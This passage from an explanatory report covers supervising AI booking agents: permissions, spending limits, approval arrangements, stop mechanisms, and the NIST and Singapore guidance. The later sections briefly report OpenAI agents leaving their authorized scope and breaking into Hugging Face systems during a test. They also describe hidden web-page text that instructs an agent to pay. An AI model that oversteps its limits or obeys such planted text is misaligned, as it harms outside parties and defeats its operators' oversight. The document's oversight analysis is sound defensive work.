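| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Average | 55% | 72.5% | |

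On average, changing the harness affects the score much more than changing the model. But the second harness adds 10 points for model A and 25 for model B, which takes model B from worse than model A to better. An evaluator who tested only the first harness would have thought model B clearly inferior. There is no single answer to how much of model B's 75% is due to the model, because model B and the second harness do better together than their separate averages would predict. Changing the harness also made a large difference in *AM-Bench* and *CEO-Bench*.

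The right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to buy a booking agent should test the whole product, with the harness it will use. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model is better should test the models in the same harness, and preferably repeat the test in several others, since a harness built around an older model may lower the new model's score. Either way, the published result should include the tools, the instructions, the step limit and the budget, because changing any of them can change the score.

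The trial with the unpublished papers shows how hard it is to tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure. A reader noted in a comment below the article by Kirgis and colleagues that the agents ran in a research version of the OpenClaw harness. A harness can watch the budget, decide when to stop exploring and call in reviewers, or prompt the model to do these things. GPT-5.6 Sol's similar result suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one model, but it doesn't show whether a better harness would have kept either model working until the deadline. Testing that would require running the same models in a second harness with the same questions and budget.

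## Permissions, supervision and stopping

A manager can't undo a failed run at a real hotel the way an evaluator can reset a simulated one. If an agent sends a bad email, the hotel receives it before the manager sees it. The person supervising an agent therefore has to decide before the run what the agent can access, and needs a way to intervene while it is working.

### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable total

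Suppose the office gives the booking agent a card with a limit of £200 per payment. Ten payments of £190 all pass, and the office has spent £1,900. An eleventh would pass too, because the rule looks at each payment separately. A total budget $B$ limits the sum of the payments $x_1, \dots, x_n$ instead:

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \le B$$

With a budget of £500, the card declines the third payment of £190. The bank or the harness has to keep the running total, including payments by sub-agents, because the model may miscount. Neither limit checks what the money is for, so a £190 payment to the wrong hotel passes both.

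Pieces of information can also be harmless separately and risky in combination. One email may give a hotel the attendees' names, a second their dietary needs and a third their arrival times. Together, the emails contain a file that the office would never have sent. The same is true of permissions. An agent that can both read the staff directory and email people outside the office can leak the directory, while an agent with only one of those permissions can't.

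### Which tools and data to grant

The usual rule in computer security is least privilege, which means granting only the access that the task needs.

| Resource | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The manager's own mailbox | A separate address for writing to venues |
| Money | The office card | A card with £500 in total that expires after two days |
| Attendees | The staff directory | The number of people and any access needs |
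| Computer | The manager's login | A closed-off environment with a browser |

People often choose the broad grants because they are quicker to set up. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents as a common pattern. If the booking agent uses the manager's password, the hotel's records show that the manager made the booking, and nobody can later tell whether it was the manager or the agent. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against access keys that stay valid for a long time, because anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. If the key expires when the agent's run ends, a thief has less time to use it.

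The list of authorized actions in the manager's specification restricts the agent only if the harness, the bank or the hotel's system blocks every other action. In October, NIST followed its August post with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. A program outside the model then allows or blocks each attempt, and a persuasive email from a hotel can't change the result.

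Narrow permissions can delay an agent's work, and they don't remove every risk. An agent without a payment card may find the only available room in town and lose it because the manager is in a meeting and can't pay. NIST notes that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a software flaw or find credentials that someone forgot to delete, so the office also has to keep its other systems secure.

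### Which actions need approval

Suppose a booking takes 400 actions, most of them searches and page views, and the manager needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approving them all would take 200 minutes, probably longer than booking the room by hand. If only six of the actions are irreversible and the manager approves just those, spending two minutes on each, approval takes 12 minutes. The manager could also review the whole run at set points, for example for five minutes every 80 actions, which takes 25 minutes in total.

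| Arrangement | Manager's time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 minutes | Totals that build up from acceptable steps, and mistakes that the manager approves out of habit |
| Approve irreversible actions only | 12 minutes | Damage from many reversible actions, and actions wrongly classed as reversible |
| Review at set points | 25 minutes | Anything that happens between two reviews, including a payment |

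The agent also has to wait for answers. If the manager takes five minutes to notice each request, 400 requests add more than 33 hours of waiting, while six add half an hour.

Requiring approval for every action can be the least safe arrangement for the actions that matter most, because a user who is asked constantly learns to click "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a manager who must approve six of an agent's 400 actions catches 80% of wrong payments, and one who must approve all 400 catches 20%. A wrong payment is then four times as likely to get through when every action needs approval. However, the manager who reviews all 400 has some chance of catching mistakes in the 394 actions that the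 other manager never sees.

If the manager approves only irreversible actions, the amount of review depends on what counts as irreversible. A sent email can't be reliably taken back. If the six actions are payments and contracts, and the agent also sends sixty emails, counting the emails raises the manager's review time from 12 minutes to 132. Most of those emails are harmless enquiries, so it makes more sense for the manager to approve the wording and a list of venues once, and let the harness send any email that matches. NIST mentions a similar idea, approved "flight plans" that cover a set of actions in advance. The approval can go out of date, though, for example if a hotel in the plan doubles its price the day after the manager approves it.

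When the manager reviews at set points, the spacing between reviews limits how long a mistake can continue. If the manager reviews every 80 actions, an error made at a random moment continues for about 40 more actions on average before anyone looks. But reviews are the only one of these arrangements in which a person sees the run as a whole, so they offer the best chance of noticing that ten small payments add up to a large one.

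The arrangements work better together because they miss different things. Approving six actions and holding five reviews takes the manager 37 minutes, and a total budget takes no time once it is in place.

Some actions can be off limits to an agent even with approval. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes a case study, from the updated version of Singapore's framework, in which actions are sorted into tiers and the agent can't take any in the highest tier. That tier covers severe actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing permissions. Permissions are a good choice for this tier because an agent that can raise its own spending limit effectively has no limit.

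### What the manager needs to see

An approval is a useful check only if the person giving it has accurate information. If the request says only "pay refundable deposit, £300", the manager is relying on the agent's description, which may be wrong. A better request includes the recipient, the amount, the total spent so far and the cancellation terms from the hotel's email.

An agent that sends a report carries on without waiting for an answer, unlike one that asks for approval. Reports suit events that the manager should know about but doesn't need to make a decision about, such as when half the budget is gone or six of ten venues are full. An agent that reports only when it finishes may spend two days on a search that the manager would have called off after an hour. One that reports every refusal causes the same fatigue as one that asks for approval of every step.

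The manager also needs a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports. An agent that wrongly believes it has asked about tax will report that it did. The harness can log every action as it happens, and NIST's tenets call for a record that the agent can't alter.

An agent's questions can also create a security risk. NIST warns that an agent can ask the user for a password and then use it to act as that user. In Anthropic's study, described below, requests for credentials or access made up 12% of the reasons its coding agent stopped to consult the user. Many such requests are legitimate, but the user should grant access through the permission system instead of typing a password into the conversation.

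### Why stopping needs design

A stop button halts the agent but not everything the agent has started. Suppose the manager stops the run at 3 p.m. on the second day. One hotel is holding a room until 5 p.m. The agent has paid a £300 deposit by card, but the hotel hasn't confirmed it. Two venues still plan to reply, and one may have taken the agent's last email as an acceptance. If nobody takes over, the office may lose the room it wanted and owe money for a different one.

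Stopping partway through a task can be worse than never starting it. If the agent is moving 40 registrations from an old list to a new one and stops after 20, neither list is complete, and a person who doesn't know about the move may send joining instructions to only half the attendees.

It therefore helps to have two ways to stop an agent. In an immediate stop, the harness refuses all further tool calls and withdraws the agent's credentials. This suits a run in which the next action could do harm. In an orderly stop, the agent starts nothing new, completes or reverses the current operation and writes a handover note. This suits a run that is being stopped only because the manager has changed their mind. An orderly stop is risky if the manager thinks the agent has misunderstood the situation, because the agent would tidy up under the same misunderstanding. A person should then tidy up instead,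 using the harness's log.

The harness should carry out either kind of stop, because the model can overlook an instruction to stop, like any other instruction in its input. Sub-agents and scheduled emails also have to stop, and withdrawing the credentials helps because it affects all of them at once.

A useful handover note lists what the agent has promised, to whom and by when. It also lists the status of each payment, the people waiting for a reply, the facts the agent hasn't confirmed and any access that is still open. In the example, the hold that ends at five should come first. The harness can fill in much of this from its log if it recorded outside actions as they happened.

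The manager also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if they don't answer a request for approval. The safe default is not to pay, but the office can then lose the room. The manager could allow the agent to pay up to £50 to extend a hold, but to make no other payments without approval.

Restarting an agent also requires care, because the room may be gone or the price may have changed. For more serious incidents, US agencies recommend confirming that the problem is contained before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

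### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest public study of how people supervise agents is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which sells agents. It analysed use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls that other companies' systems made through Anthropic's models between late 2025 and early 2026.

In Claude Code, users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

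That reading is plausible, because someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But the two trends are separate averages, so they don't show that the same people turn off approvals and watch closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions either style of supervision prevented.

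Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The agent's stops are useful because it may notice that it lacks information before a person would. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

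The tool calls from other companies' systems give a broader but less detailed picture.

| Share of tool calls | |
|---|---|
| From agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| With a person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |

The last figure supports reserving approval for irreversible actions, since a run of 400 actions would need about three approvals. But the sample still contained about 8,000 irreversible calls. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so there was less supervision where mistakes were probably harder to spot. Claude made all of these classifications, usually from one call and its context. It sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits. Some calls may have come from tests with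 no real consequences, and some companies may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test a result and often undo it.

The latest *AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, rated autonomy on five levels according to how much control the user has, from directing every decision to only observing. Chat assistants mostly fell in the lowest three levels and browser agents in the top two. Business agents were often at the lowest levels while someone was designing them, but in the top three once they were in use and an event such as a new email could start them running.

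Of the 30 products, 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four others run autonomously but documented no way to do this. Some business platforms let the user stop agents only all at once, so an office might be slow to stop a faulty booking agent if that would also stop its customer-service agent. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene during a task. Ten products showed a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

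Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the products. A product may have a stop button that its documents don't mention, and developers may have added controls since. But users deciding whether to trust an agent start from the same documents.

### Who answers for the result

When an agent gets a booking wrong, several parties are involved: the manager who set the task, the office that supplied the card, the company that built the harness and the company that trained the model. Staufer and colleagues describe a business agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see the other's part. The platform can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model.

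IMDA, the Singapore government agency behind the framework, similarly notes that accountability is spread across many parties, and recommends defining each party's responsibilities, including those of outside suppliers. For the booking, the office could name one person to set the limits, one to approve payments and one to deal with the hotel if something goes wrong. In a small office, the manager may do all three. Whoever is responsible for the run needs access to its log and the authority to stop it.

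The people and businesses that an agent contacts also have an interest in knowing that it is an agent. For 21 of the 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. A hotel that receives three contradictory emails may not know that an agent wrote them or whom to call. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from.

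### Official guidance and what is binding

Singapore's guidance applies most directly to an office that uses an agent. The government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents from other suppliers, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. An office could test this by adding an incorrect payment request to the real ones and checking whether the manager catches it.

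Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If an agent breaches a contract or mishandles personal data, the organisation can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

In early 2026, the US agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the aim as industry-led technical standards and open protocols that would help agents act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. The ten tenets on identity come from a related NIST project. They are a starting point for a practice guide with worked examples, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. Companies aren't required to follow any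 of this, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence what buyers require and what supervisory authorities do.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber-security agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go beyond their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their central term, "control incident", means an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But if hidden text on a hotel's web page told the agent to pay, the payment would count as instructed by an attacker, and the agencies would not treat it as primarily a control incident. The loss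 is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because only the second calls for protection against hostile text.

The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find gaps in their controls often, and to build ways to block, contain or terminate those agents quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went outside their authorized scope to pursue the test's goal and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' guidance leaves the victims of such incidents exposed. Parnes is an executive at a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject. The concern is still reasonable, because the recommended steps include notifying the government, which doesn't by itself help an outside company find out what an agent did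 to its systems.

### The case for more autonomy and the case for limits

Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. It also believes that current models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The product and the way staff used it also changed during those months, so the drop in interventions may not have caused the improvement, though it didn't prevent it.

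Anthropic benefits when people use agents more, but the estimate of the manager's workload supports the company's point about approvals without relying on its data. An office that spends 200 minutes supervising one booking has no reason to use an agent.

The case for limits rests on rare, serious mistakes that don't show up in averages. Mitchell and colleagues, cited in Anthropic's study, argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Most of the experience with agents so far comes from programming, where mistakes are easier to find and undo than they are in a booking. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

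The two positions conflict less when applied to particular actions instead of the agent as a whole. The booking agent can search and compare prices without supervision, because a mistake there does little harm and the manager can see it before paying. There is more reason to require approval for the payment itself, and this is compatible with Anthropic's argument, since Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action.

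The office can also loosen limits as it gains experience. Enterprise Security Tech reports that government agencies advise starting agents on low-risk tasks and extending their autonomy only as security controls mature. The manager might let the agent draft emails at first, then send them, then place holds and finally pay deposits. But a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has made 50 bookings without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 6%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of making 50 bookings without one. The office would need about 300 bookings without a serious mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. A £500 limit on the card caps the agent's spending from the first booking, whatever the true rate is.
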